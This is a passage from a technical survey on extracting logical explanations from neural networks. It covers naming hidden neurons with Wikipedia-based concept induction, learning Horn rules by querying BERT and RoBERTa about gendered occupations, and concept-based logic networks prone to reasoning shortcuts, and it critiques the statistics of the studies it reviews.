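Masking one word at a time can also miss causes. In "sad and depressed", the unit may stay active whichever word is masked, so neither would count as a cause. To test the grounding, Geng and colleagues compared the words it found for sadness with an existing emotion dictionary. The words reached an F1 score of 0.499, against 0.297 for the dictionary. F1 combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are sad, and it equals 0.5 when both shares are half. The rules over hidden units probably do considerably better, given their overall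 accuracy, so replacing the units with words seems to lose much of what the rules express.

NeSyFOLD, a method by Padalkar and colleagues, applies a similar idea to image networks. Its units are filters, the pattern detectors that a convolutional network moves across an image. The method turns each filter into a true-or-false fact about the image and learns a logic program from those facts. A rule might classify an image as a bathroom if filter 12 is active and filter 40 is not. As with NeuroLogic, somebody still has to find out what each filter detects.

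### Looking for a name in Wikipedia

One way to name a unit is concept induction, which treats the name as a small theory to induce from images that strongly activate the unit (positive examples) and images that don't (negative examples). Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, used it to name individual neurons.

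Their background theory was a hierarchy of about two million classes that earlier researchers had built from Wikipedia, without this network or task in mind. It contains only axioms of the form "every C is a D". DL-Learner, which induced the train theories, could not handle a hierarchy this large, so they used ECII, a faster program that takes shortcuts in its search.

The network was a ResNet50V2, an image classifier, which they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, bedrooms, highways and streets. Its accuracy on validation images was 86%. They studied the 64 neurons of its dense layer, close to the output, in these steps:

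1. Run 1,370 images through the network and note each neuron's highest activation. The images come from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have annotated the objects.
2. Take as positive examples the images that reach at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, and as negative examples those that reach at most 20%.
3. Link each image to the hierarchy through its annotated objects. If the annotations list a door, the image becomes an example of the Wikipedia class "door".
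4. Let ECII propose names and rank them by coverage, the share of examples that a name classifies correctly.
5. Search Google Images for the best name and check whether the new images activate the neuron.

The last step is necessary because a name can have high coverage and still describe a neuron badly. Every name had a coverage above 0.96, and "spatula and nuts", the name for neuron 25, had 0.999. Yet only 2.4% of the new images found under that name activated the neuron. Few images come near a neuron's maximum activation, so most examples are negative and they largely determine the score. With 5 positive and 995 negative examples, a name that fitted none of the images would have a coverage of 0.995. With so many classes, some will also fit a handful of positive images by chance, just as rules mined from a small table can.

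### Neuron 1 and its three names

Neuron 1's highest activation was 10.90. The positive examples were images that activated it to at least 8.72 (80% of that maximum), and the negative examples were images that activated it to at most 2.18 (20%). ECII's best proposal for its name was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994. The name passed the test, although some of the positive images may not have contained a crosswalk.

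Dalal and colleagues searched for "crosswalk" and collected 233 new images. They used 186 of them for the first test, and 165 (88.7%) activated neuron 1, compared with 28.9% of images found under the other neurons' names. They had decided to confirm a name if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron, so they confirmed "crosswalk" for neuron 1. Of the remaining 47 crosswalk images, 43 activated it too. In a Mann–Whitney test, which compares how two groups rank, crosswalk images activated it more strongly than other images did (p < 0.00001).

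The threshold for "activating" the neuron is less clear. According to the 2023 paper, an image had to reach 8.72. But the median activation of the 47 images was 4.13, so at least half of them fell far short, and the number that passed cannot have been 43. For several other neurons, a later paper by some of the same researchers gives the same percentages as the 2023 paper, but defines them as the share of images with any activation above zero, so the test was probably much weaker than described.

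Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, obtained names for the same neurons from two other sources. One was CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained to match images with text and picks names from 20,000 common English words. The other was GPT-4, a language model, which received lists of the objects in the positive and negative images and had to state what distinguished them. For neuron 1, the three methods produced three different names:

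| Method | Name for neuron 1 | Images of that name activating it | Other images activating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECII | Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4 | Street scene | 92.1% | 29.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Restaurants | 32.1% | 33.9% |

The label "restaurants" fails, but "crosswalk" and "street scene" do about equally well. Most crosswalks are in streets, so a neuron that detects streets would also respond to images of crosswalks. Some images of central reservations, roads with cars and fire hydrants also activated neuron 1, which fits "street scene" better. The network's task includes recognising streets, so a street neuron this close to the output would not be surprising. A better test would use pictures of streets without crosswalks. If they activated the neuron as strongly as pictures with crosswalks, "crosswalk" would be too narrow.

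ECII was unlikely to propose "street scene" because the images were linked to the hierarchy by the objects in them, not by scene type.

### How many names held up

Of the 64 neurons, 50 responded to at least one image, and ECII's name was confirmed for 20 of these. The results for all three methods were:

| | ECII | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed name | 20 | 8 | 27 |
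| Different names among them | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons that also passed the Mann–Whitney test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

GPT-4 named the most neurons, but it often repeated names, such as "living room" and "street scene". Dalal and colleagues prefer to count distinct names, and report 19 for ECII, 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 12 for GPT-4 after the statistical test. Their tables give 18, 5 and 14, because two of ECII's neurons are both called "skyscraper", and two GPT-4 names that each failed the test for one neuron passed it for others. ECII still leads, but by four names instead of seven.

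Which method is better depends on the purpose. Saying that a network recognised a bedroom because its bedroom neuron was active is true but explains very little. ECII's more specific names are potentially more informative, but they are also easier to get wrong, and "crosswalk" may be an example. The comparison isn't quite even, because each method's names were checked on images found by searching for those names.

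Dalal and colleagues also argue that ECII, unlike the other two methods, is itself explainable because it reasons from explicit axioms. One can trace why ECII proposed "crosswalk", but that doesn't make the name more likely to be right.

Another weakness of the 80% rule is that it does not account for how a neuron responds to other images. Neuron 43 was named "central reservation" because 95.5% of central reservation images activated it, but 85.0% of other images did too. "Fire escape" failed for neuron 23 despite a much wider gap, with 61.1% of fire escape images activating it compared with 18.3% of others. A neuron that responded to every image would pass the rule for any name. The Mann–Whitney test partly corrects this. It rejected "building" for neuron 0, which was activated by 81.0% of building images and 73.4% of other images.

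### How often a confirmed name is wrong

To address this problem, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured the share of images without the named object that nevertheless activate the neuron. They call this share the error margin. They first estimated it from Google images and then checked it on 1,050 ADE20K images, for which crowd workers had added missing annotations. They expected the margins on ADE20K to be similar or lower. For "crosswalk", they found:

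| Activation required, as a share of the maximum | Google images | ADE20K images |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 28.2% | 21.5% |
| Above 20% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Above 40% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Above 60% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The expectation held only for the lowest threshold. Above 40% of the maximum, the margin was more than six times as high on ADE20K as on the Google images. Across all 33 names, the margin was significantly lower on ADE20K for 13 names at the lowest threshold and for 23 at the highest. Dalal and colleagues then ran a second test on the names that had passed and again found lower margins, but this result was almost guaranteed because they had selected those names for their lower margins.

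A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more crosswalks. For neuron 1, 40% of the original maximum is 4.36, which is above the median of 4.13 for the 47 crosswalk images, so at least half of them would no longer reach the threshold.

The error margin is a share of the images without the named object, not of the images that activate the neuron. For the name "buffet", the margin is 12.4% at the 20% threshold, and Dalal and colleagues mistakenly take this to mean that the neuron is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases when it signals a buffet. The two error rates differ greatly when the object is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images show a crosswalk and that any activation of neuron 1 counts. With the rates from the first test, the neuron would activate for about 44 of the 50 and for about 275 of the other 950, so only 44 of its 319 activations, or 14%, would be correct.

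### One neuron, several meanings

Neurons that respond to several things are not necessarily a fault of the method, because networks can spread information over many neurons. There is evidence that this one does. Neuron 25 barely responded to images of spatulas and nuts, so its name was wrong, but a separate classifier that read all 64 neurons in the layer could tell whether an image showed a spatula with 92% accuracy.

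Dalal and colleagues therefore also tried naming groups of neurons. Neuron 22 is active for 99.4% of skyscraper images, but also for 54.9% of images without a skyscraper. Requiring neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 to all be active reduces the false positives to 13.1% of images without a skyscraper, but also reduces the share of skyscraper images detected to 80.6%.

Sixty-four neurons have 2⁶⁴ possible groups, too many to test. Dalal and colleagues considered only neurons whose individual names were related, such as "skyscraper" and "edifice". This search can refine a name that single neurons already suggest, but it cannot find a concept that only appears when neurons with unrelated names are combined.

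### Names for textures, and reliance on background

ECII can use only the part of its hierarchy of two million classes that the image annotations reach. For example, annotations that list a door and a window can't lead it to the name "horizontal lines". In 2023 Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that neurons may respond to the position of lines, round shapes, contrast or colour instead of objects, and suggested building background knowledge about such features.

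Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi did so in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026) for networks that classify photographs of plants. Earlier tests had shown that some of these networks can rely on the background. In those tests, researchers cut five 20 × 20 pixel patches from each photograph, enlarged them and used the trained network to classify each one. Most patches showed little or nothing of the plant, yet accuracy was often well above chance.

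In the new study, Dalal and colleagues investigated what the neurons respond to in these patches. They measured properties such as edges and textures, divided each measurement into intervals and wrote the results into an ontology. DL-Learner then induced a description for each neuron from 70% of the patches, for example that a certain texture measurement lies between 0.105 and 0.150. They confirmed a description if, among the other 30%, patches that fitted it activated the neuron significantly more strongly than patches that didn't, with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a patch that fits activates the neuron more strongly than one that doesn't, minus the probability of the reverse.

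The study covered four network architectures, three depths and five datasets. Of 48,013 descriptions tested, 13,164 (27.4%) were confirmed. If a network's reliance on background made its neurons easier to describe, the confirmation rate should rise with accuracy on the patches, but it doesn't:

| Dataset | Network accuracy on patches | Chance | Descriptions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 91.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
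| OpenSprayer | 70.2% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 33.6% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 16.9% | 9.1% | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 1.7% | 1.0% | 28.0% |

The evidence that these networks use the background therefore comes from the patch tests, not the descriptions. However, the chance figures for those tests assume that all classes are equally common. In an unbalanced dataset, a network can beat those figures by favouring the most common class, and Dalal and colleagues note that this explains part of the effect.

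Descriptions were confirmed most often in the middle layers of the networks, at 40.2%, compared with 12.0% in the deepest layers studied. Part of this difference could come from the measurements, which a language model chose. Two of the most successful kinds, edge statistics and Gabor filters (which detect stripes of a given width and direction), were tested only in the middle layers. But Tamura features, which measure properties such as coarseness and contrast, were tested at all three depths, and their confirmation rate also fell, from 55.2% to 33.6%.

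Dalal and colleagues leave open whether the described features cause the network's answers, and propose testing this in future work by changing those features. Their descriptions also concern enlarged patches, which look very different from whole photographs, so a neuron may behave differently on the images the network normally receives. Measurements of texture extend the vocabulary beyond objects, but a farmer would learn more from "crosswalk" than from a range of Gabor filter values.

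### A wrong name in a correct rule

A naming error does more damage in a rule over hidden units than in a single label. Suppose the scene network answers "street" exactly when neurons 1 and 48 are both active. This rule has 100% fidelity whatever the neurons are called. ECII names them "crosswalk" and "road", so the translated rule is that the network answers "street" exactly when an image shows a crosswalk and a road. If neuron 1 actually detects streets in general, the translated rule is false, because the network would also answer "street" for a road with no crosswalk. A reader who noticed this would look for the mistake in the network instead of in the name.

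The problem resembles a reasoning shortcut, in which the answers are right but the concepts do not mean what their names say. It also gets worse as rules get longer. A name can pass Dalal and colleagues' first test if 80% of its images activate the neuron. If the names of three neurons each just pass and the neurons' failures are independent, a rule that requires all three would apply to only about 51% of the images that show all three concepts (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

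One can measure this damage by scoring the rule twice. The first score applies the rule to the activations and shows whether it matches the network. The second applies the translated rule to human labels of the named concepts in a set of images and compares the results with the network's answers. If the first score is high and the second is low, the naming probably caused the drop. This check needs human labels, which naming units afterwards was partly meant to avoid, but only for the concepts that appear in the rules.

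## Questioning a language model to recover the rules it follows

Rules over a network's hidden units need names for those units, and the names can be wrong. A program can avoid this problem by questioning the model in words and generalising from its answers. The resulting rules use the vocabulary of the questions, and nobody has to look inside the network. But the rules describe only how the model answers, and many different theories can fit the same answers. Learning theorists have studied since the 1980s which questions are enough to identify the right theory.

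### Two kinds of question

In exact learning, a framework that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, a program called the learner has to identify an unknown target theory by asking questions. Each case the learner can ask about is a list saying which of a fixed set of variables are true. The learner can ask two kinds of question:

- A membership query asks whether the target allows a particular case.
- An equivalence query asks whether the learner's current theory agrees with the target on every case. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a case where the two differ.

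Making an equivalence query is like putting a theory into use and waiting for users to report errors. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) uses equivalence queries to model how developers revise a deployed language model after users flag bad responses.

### Learning Horn rules

A Horn rule has any number of conditions joined by "and", and at most one conclusion. For example, "if a and b, then c" is a Horn rule, written ab → c for short. The rule ab → ⊥, where ⊥ means "false", has no conclusion, so it means that a and b cannot both be true. "If a, then b or c" is not a Horn rule because it has two alternative conclusions.

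Angluin, Frazier and Pitt (1992), in *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses*, gave an algorithm that learns any set of Horn rules:

1. Start with no rules and an empty list of forbidden cases.
2. Make an equivalence query, and stop if the answer is yes.
3. If the target allows the counterexample, delete every rule that forbids it, and return to step 2.
4. If the target forbids the counterexample, intersect it with each case on the list, keeping only the variables that are true in both. Find the first listed case that this makes smaller and for which a membership query confirms that the target forbids the smaller case too. Replace the listed case with the smaller one. If there is no such case, add the counterexample to the end of the list.
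5. Rebuild the rules from the list. For each listed case, the true variables become the conditions, and each false variable in turn becomes a conclusion, as does ⊥. Return to step 2.

Suppose that there are four variables and the target is ac → d and ab → c. The following run is based on one that Angluin and colleagues give, with the steps they skip filled in. Each case is written as the variables that are true in it:

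| Counterexample | Target | Action | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | forbids it | List abc | abc → d, abc → ⊥ |
| abcd | allows it | Delete one rule | abc → d |
| abd | forbids it | Intersect with abc to get ab, which the target forbids, so replace abc with ab | ab → c, ab → d, ab → ⊥ |
| abcd | allows it | Delete one rule | ab → c, ab → d |
| ac | forbids it | Intersect with ab to get a, which the target allows, so list ac as well | ab → c, ab → d, ab → ⊥, ac → b, ac → d, ac → ⊥ |
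| abcd | allows it | Delete two rules | ab → c, ab → d, ac → b, ac → d |
| acd | allows it | Delete one rule | ab → c, ab → d, ac → d |

The final rules are equivalent to the target. The extra rule, ab → d, follows from the other two.

The intersections remove unnecessary conditions. Without them, the learner could collect a huge number of rules that are true but too narrow. Angluin and colleagues give an example in which the target is just a → ⊥ and every counterexample sets a and exactly half of the other variables to true. With 30 other variables, there are about 155 million such cases, and each would need its own rule.

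For a target with m rules and n variables, an improved version of the algorithm needs at most on the order of m × n equivalence queries and m² × n membership queries. No algorithm can learn every set of Horn rules in polynomial time from only one kind of query.

### Replacing equivalence queries with samples

A neural network can answer a membership query, because the learner only has to give it one input and read the output. But it can't answer an equivalence query, which requires comparing a theory with the network's behaviour on every input. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls answering equivalence queries "almost always infeasible" for practical systems. Learners usually test random inputs instead and treat any disagreement between the theory and the network as the counterexample.

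Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, derive how many cases to try. If a theory is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases, the chance that l random cases all miss the error is below (1 − ε)ˡ. Since the learner makes many equivalence queries, and each is another chance to accept a bad theory, they limit the chance of failure to δ/2ⁱ for the i-th query. These chances add up to less than δ. To stay within the limit, it is enough to sample

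- ⌈(1/ε) × (i + ln(1/δ))⌉ cases for the i-th query,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tenth query needs 10 × (10 + 2.996), or 130 cases. If the learner follows this schedule until a sample contains no counterexample, there is at least a 95% chance that its final theory is wrong on at most 10% of cases. Such a theory is called probably approximately correct, or PAC.

An error tolerance (ε) of 10% can be far too loose. In a table of animals, most combinations of attributes never occur, so a theory that forbids every combination is wrong only about the few that do. Borchmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their experiment with 101 animals shows how many more questions a smaller ε can require. The complete Horn theory of that table has 141 implications. With ε set to 1%, the learner found 24 implications after about 60,000 questions. With ε at 0.01%, it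 found 95 after 53 million.

### Behaviour that Horn rules cannot express

A network's behaviour may not follow any set of Horn rules. A Horn theory that allows two cases must also allow their intersection, which a network doesn't have to do. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a target that forbids a and requires b or c. This target allows {b, d} and {c, d} but forbids their intersection, {d}.

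On this target, the 1992 algorithm can run forever. If the first counterexample is d, the algorithm adds d → a, d → b, d → c and d → ⊥. The allowed case bd then removes every rule except d → b, and cd removes that one. The theory is then empty again, so d can be the next counterexample.

The learner therefore aims for the Horn envelope, the strongest Horn theory that the behaviour satisfies. In this example the envelope contains only a → ⊥, which omits the requirement "b or c". Of the 16 possible cases, the target allows six and the envelope allows eight, so the envelope wrongly allows two. An explanation based on the envelope could not use the fact that b or c must hold.

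Blum and colleagues changed the algorithm so that it always stops. It stores the allowed cases and checks whether a forbidden case is exactly the intersection of some of them. If it is, no Horn rule can exclude the forbidden case without also excluding an allowed one, so the algorithm adds a separate rule that excludes only that case, such as "if d, then a or b or c". The final theory omits these separate rules. The algorithm takes polynomial time if the behaviour is close to Horn, but exponential time in the worst case.

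Another option is to extract a decision tree, which avoids this restriction because it can represent any yes-or-no function of the chosen attributes. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) did this with language models, with a PAC guarantee of fidelity under specific conditions. The trees also revealed gender bias about occupations, the subject of Blum and colleagues' experiments.

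### Ten occupations and a missing pronoun

Blum and colleagues questioned BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, four older language models that fill in a missing word. Every question used the sentence "___ was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]". They offered five periods, nine places and ten occupations, and each attribute could also be unknown. Each of these 24 options is a variable, and two more for male and female bring the total to 26.

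For a membership query, the program turns the case into a sentence and checks whether the model's pronoun matches the gender in the case. For example, if the case describes a female dancer born in Africa after 1970 and the model fills in "she", the answer is yes. For an equivalence query, the program generates random cases with at most one value per attribute.

The researchers ran the learner ten times on each model with each of three limits, 50, 100 and 200 equivalence queries. They treated a rule as reliable if at least seven of the ten runs found it. With 200 queries, the reliable rules amount to the following pronoun choices:

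| Occupation | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | she | she | she | she |
| Priest, footballer, banker, mathematician | he | he | he | he |
| Lawyer | he | "she" only in Australia | he | he |
| Diplomat | he | he | he | "she" only in Oceania |
| Dancer | she in Europe, North America and South America | she | she in Africa and Oceania | she |
| Singer | no reliable rule | she | he if born 1951–1970 | she if born 1951–1970 |
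| Fashion designer | he if born 1875–1951 | "he" only if born before 1875 in "the Americas" | she in Australia | she |

The entry "she" for nurses stands for the rule "nurse and male → ⊥". All ten runs on every model produced this rule and the four rules that exclude female priests, footballers, bankers and mathematicians. The rules for the other occupations vary more between models. For singers born between 1951 and 1970, the two RoBERTa models have opposite rules.

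The agreement is less surprising than it looks because Blum and colleagues chose the ten occupations after an ordinary probing test had found them clearly biased. That test averaged the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". The rules add information because an average can hide exceptions. If the rule "Nurse and male → ⊥" holds, the model prefers "she" for a nurse in every period and place offered.

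But the rules don't show how strong the preference is. For one male German nurse born in 1905, a model gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7%. The answer to the membership query would have been the same at 51% and 49%. A reader who takes "nurse and male → ⊥" literally would think the model rules out male nurses, when it only gives "he" a lower probability than "she".

### How samples and wording affect the rules

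Blum and colleagues don't state how many cases they sampled for each equivalence query, so readers can't calculate a PAC guarantee for their theories. A run that stops at its query limit has no such guarantee, because it may stop while counterexamples remain. The limit affected at least one rule. After 100 queries, seven runs on RoBERTa-large had produced the rule that the model uses "he" for a singer only if the singer was born before 1875. Blum and colleagues write that the same rules appear in all ten runs with 200 queries, but their table for 200 queries has only the narrower rule about singers born between 1951 and 1970. The broader rule may have been a guess that later counterexamples refuted.

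Sampling can also miss rare exceptions. There are 6 × 10 × 11 × 3 = 1,980 possible cases with at most one value per attribute. Suppose a learner concludes that BERT-large never uses "she" for a lawyer, when it does in Australia. The learner's theory is then wrong on 12 cases, because for each of the six periods, including "unknown", it wrongly forbids a female lawyer in Australia and wrongly allows a male one. If every case is equally likely, a sample of 130 misses all 12 about 45% of the time. The theory would easily meet a 10% error limit while omitting an exception that might interest an auditor.

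Sampling is unnecessary for an experiment this small. Gender doesn't appear in the sentence, so there are only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences, and giving each one to the model once would show which pronoun it chooses. A single run of the learning algorithm with 200 equivalence queries took 12 to 16 hours. The algorithm becomes worthwhile when there are too many sentences to list, for instance ten billion for ten attributes with ten values each.

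The choice of cases also affects what a low error rate means. If the learner had sampled from all 2²⁶ combinations of the variables, about 67 million, nearly all would have given someone several occupations or birthplaces. If those combinations count as forbidden, a theory that forbade everything would be wrong on at most 1,980 of the 67 million, or 0.003%. Restricting the sample avoids this, but still gives a footballer born in "Eurasia" before 1875 as much weight as one born in Europe after 1970. Blum and colleagues consider it an advantage that the learner can try inputs unlike the training data, but an auditor who wants to know how a model treats typical users would need a sample of typical sentences.

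Blum and colleagues extracted all the rules with a single sentence pattern, which uses the present tense even for people born before 1875. Earlier research they cite found that changing only the tense of such a sentence alters the link between gender and occupation, so "was a nurse" might produce different rules. One could repeat the experiment with several patterns and keep only the rules that appear with all of them.

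Blum and colleagues also encode "in an unknown place" by making all nine place variables false, which treats a person whose birthplace is unknown as someone born in none of the nine places. Persia and Ozaki (2022), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks with Partial Interpretations*, distinguish these cases by allowing some variables to be unknown. They use Angluin's algorithm to learn Horn rules by querying a network with such partly specified cases. Their approach suits questions in ordinary language, which usually leave most facts about a person unspecified.

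### Asking newer models about categories

BERT and RoBERTa only fill in blanks, but newer language models can answer questions about general statements directly. *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, 2025) uses such answers to build ontologies in EL, a description logic that can express statements such as "every conifer is a gymnosperm that bears cones". A person supplies the vocabulary, and the learning algorithm queries the model with questions such as "Can Algae be considered a subcategory of Plant?"

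Here a membership query is about an axiom instead of a single case. The learner first asks about pairs of named concepts, then looks for more complex axioms, again using random samples in place of equivalence queries. If H is the set of possible theories and |H| is its size, the sample needs at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε axioms. If a theory consists of ten axioms, each chosen from 1,500 possibilities, |H| is at most 1,500¹⁰. With the values the researchers used, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, 378 axioms are enough.

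An error limit of 20% is easy to meet when most random axioms are false. If the model answers "no" to 95% of them, a theory with no axioms matches 95% of its answers.

Magnini and colleagues found that some models tended to answer "true" whenever a question was long, so they removed redundant concepts and split some long questions into shorter ones. Unlike a logical reasoner, a language model can also contradict itself. If the model gave different answers to the same question, the researchers kept the first. If it rejected an axiom that followed from others it had accepted, they counted the axiom as true.

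That last choice makes the theory consistent but can spread a mistake. Suppose a model classifies "every whale is a fish" and "every fish has gills" as true, but correctly classifies "every whale has gills" as false. The learned theory would still include the third statement, so it would be wrong about both whales and the model's answer.

### A theory of the model, not of nurses

The pronoun rules are claims about a model's choices. "Nurse and male → ⊥" may describe all four models correctly, but it is false of people, since the researchers' own data include a male German nurse. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the world because they learned from overlapping text and could have picked up the same stereotype. Magnini and colleagues ask about the world directly, but they still get only a model's assertions, so they compare the learned theories with ontologies written by people.

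An auditor can test each learned rule against records of real people. Any rule that describes the model but has exceptions in the records is a possible bias to investigate. Blum and colleagues had already collected such records from Wikidata, a public database, for their probing test.

Using the same rule as background theory would be a mistake. Suppose a hiring program accepts every woman and rejects every man, and someone explains its decisions using the learned rules as background, as Yu and colleagues do with rules mined from a table. If everyone is assumed to be male or female, "nurse and male → ⊥" implies that every nurse is a woman. "The applicant is a nurse" then counts as a complete explanation for accepting a female nurse. This explanation omits gender and implies that the program would accept any nurse, although it would reject a male one.

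## Learning concepts and rules at the same time

Researchers have also built networks designed to yield axioms, unlike the language models and the train networks. One part turns an input into concepts, such as the colour of a bird's beak, and another predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A program can write the second part out as a logical formula. The approach works fairly well when people have labelled the concepts. When they haven't, the network has to learn concepts and rules together from the final answers, and it can get both wrong even if all its answers are right.

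### From concept scores to a formula

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of networks that take a score between 0 and 1 for each human-defined concept and are trained to favour a structure simple enough to turn into formulas. These networks can classify data directly, take the concept scores from an image network, or imitate an existing black-box model to explain it. A formula that defined "wolf" as "snow and trees", for example, would reveal a bias in the training pictures.

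Several of the same researchers designed a layer that selects the concepts, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, describe. For each class, it works as follows:

1. For each concept j, add up the absolute values of the weights that lead from it into the network. The total, γⱼ, measures how strongly the network uses the concept.
2. Turn the totals into shares that add up to 1: αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ), where the user chooses the constant τ.
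3. Divide every share by the largest one, and multiply each concept's score by the result before passing it on. A concept with a result near 0 has almost no influence.
4. After training, keep only the concepts whose result is at least 0.5. Round their scores and the network's output to 0 or 1.
5. List the rounded values for many inputs in a truth table.
6. Join the conditions in each "yes" row with "and", join the rows with "or", and simplify.

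Training minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the entropy of the shares, −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ. The entropy is 0 when one concept has the whole share and highest when all shares are equal, so the network learns to rely on few concepts. The result in step 3 equals exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/τ), so a concept survives step 4 only if its total is within about 0.69τ of the largest.

Consider a staircase lamp with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or", or XOR. Suppose that a network receives scores for "left switch up", "right switch up" and "door open", that the totals after training are 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, and that τ is 1. The results in step 3 are then 1, 0.90 and 0.02, so the door drops out. Five pictures might give this table:

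| Picture | Left up | Right up | Door open | Network's output | Row of the truth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 1, 0: yes |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0, 1: yes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1, 1: no |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0, 0: no |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 1, 0: yes |

The "yes" rows give the axiom

- On ≡ (LeftUp ⊓ ¬RightUp) ⊔ (¬LeftUp ⊓ RightUp).

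The formula can differ from the network in two ways. Rounding treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, although the network's output may differ between them. The formula is also false for any combination missing from the table, whatever the network would output. Without picture 2, for example, the axiom would be that the lamp is on when only the left switch is up. Barbiero and colleagues add rows in order of how many inputs they cover, and stop when another row no longer improves accuracy on validation data. This shortens the formula but can leave out rare cases.

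### Results with labelled concepts

Barbiero and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of model, and the fidelity of the formulas to the entropy network:

| Task | Entropy network | Decision tree | Ordinary neural network | Fidelity of formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II: will a patient survive intensive care? | 79.1% | 77.5% | 77.8% | 79.1% |
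| V-Dem: is a country an electoral democracy? | 94.5% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| MNIST: is a handwritten digit odd or even? | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| CUB: which of 200 bird species is in a picture? | 93.0% | 81.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% |

The network was about as accurate as an ordinary one and much more accurate than the decision tree on two tasks, although the researchers had limited the tree's height to keep its rules short. They measured a formula's length by its number of terms and assumed a layperson can handle about nine at most. Their formulas were far shorter than those from decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, and almost as accurate. On the digits, only their method recovered the correct definitions, such as that a digit is odd if it is one, three, five, seven or nine.

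On MIMIC-II, the formula's prediction differed from the network's for one patient in five, so the formula is a poor guide to the network in the task where a wrong explanation could do the most harm. On CUB, if the 99.9% fidelity is an average of yes-or-no agreement over the 200 species, a formula that always output "no" would already score about 99.5%. The formulas also varied with the training data. Barbiero and colleagues measured how often the same concepts reappeared across five training runs, and found 100% consistency on the digits but only 29% on MIMIC-II and 36% on CUB.

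For pictures, fidelity measures only how well a formula describes the step from concepts to classes. A separate image network supplied the concept scores, so a formula can have perfect fidelity even if that network labels a yellow beak as orange. Training the image network also takes many labels. CUB has 11,788 pictures with 312 yes-or-no attributes each, or about 3.7 million labels.

These results date from 2021, and much of the later work tries to avoid the labelling. Some researchers obtain concept labels from large pretrained models. Others train systems to learn the concepts and rules together from the final answers, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) lists half a dozen such methods. One of them, Deep Symbolic Learning (Daniele and colleagues, 2023), learns to assign a symbol to each object in the input and, at the same time, fills in a truth table that connects the symbols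 to the answer.

### Reading a switch upside down

Suppose that nobody labels the switches, and a network has to learn from photographs of them and from whether the lamp is on. The answers don't tell it which position is "up". If it reads both switches upside down, the XOR rule still works, because exactly one switch is up whenever exactly one is down. If it reads only one upside down, XOR gives the wrong answer for every picture. But a network that learns its own rule can simply learn the opposite one:

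| How the network reads the switches | With the rule fixed as XOR | With a learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both correctly | Fits | Fits, with XOR |
| Both upside down | Fits | Fits, with XOR |
| Only the left upside down | Wrong on every picture | Fits, with "not XOR" |
| Only the right upside down | Wrong on every picture | Fits, with "not XOR" |

Two of the four readings fit when the rule is fixed, and all four fit when the network learns the rule. Someone who trusts the names could therefore adopt the false axiom that the lamp is on when both switches are in the same position, even though the network always answers correctly.

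An inverted concept is easy to repair. A few labelled photographs would show that the network's "up" means "down", and swapping the two names would correct both the concept and the rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* therefore treats solutions that differ only by such renaming as equivalent.

Renaming cannot repair every solution. If the network receives both switches as input at once, its concept "left switch up" may come to mean "exactly one switch is up". It can then ignore the other concept and learn the rule that the lamp is on when "left switch up" is true. The entropy penalty would favour this solution, because the entropy is 0 when one concept has all the importance and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two concepts are equally important. A preference for simple rules is therefore much riskier when the network can change what the concepts mean. Barbiero and colleagues did not face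 this problem, because their concepts came from human labels or directly from the data.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A formal definition separates the reading of the concepts from the rule. Let g be the true concept values of an input, α(g) the values that the network reads, β its rule for turning concept values into an answer, and β\* the true rule. A network fits the training data perfectly if
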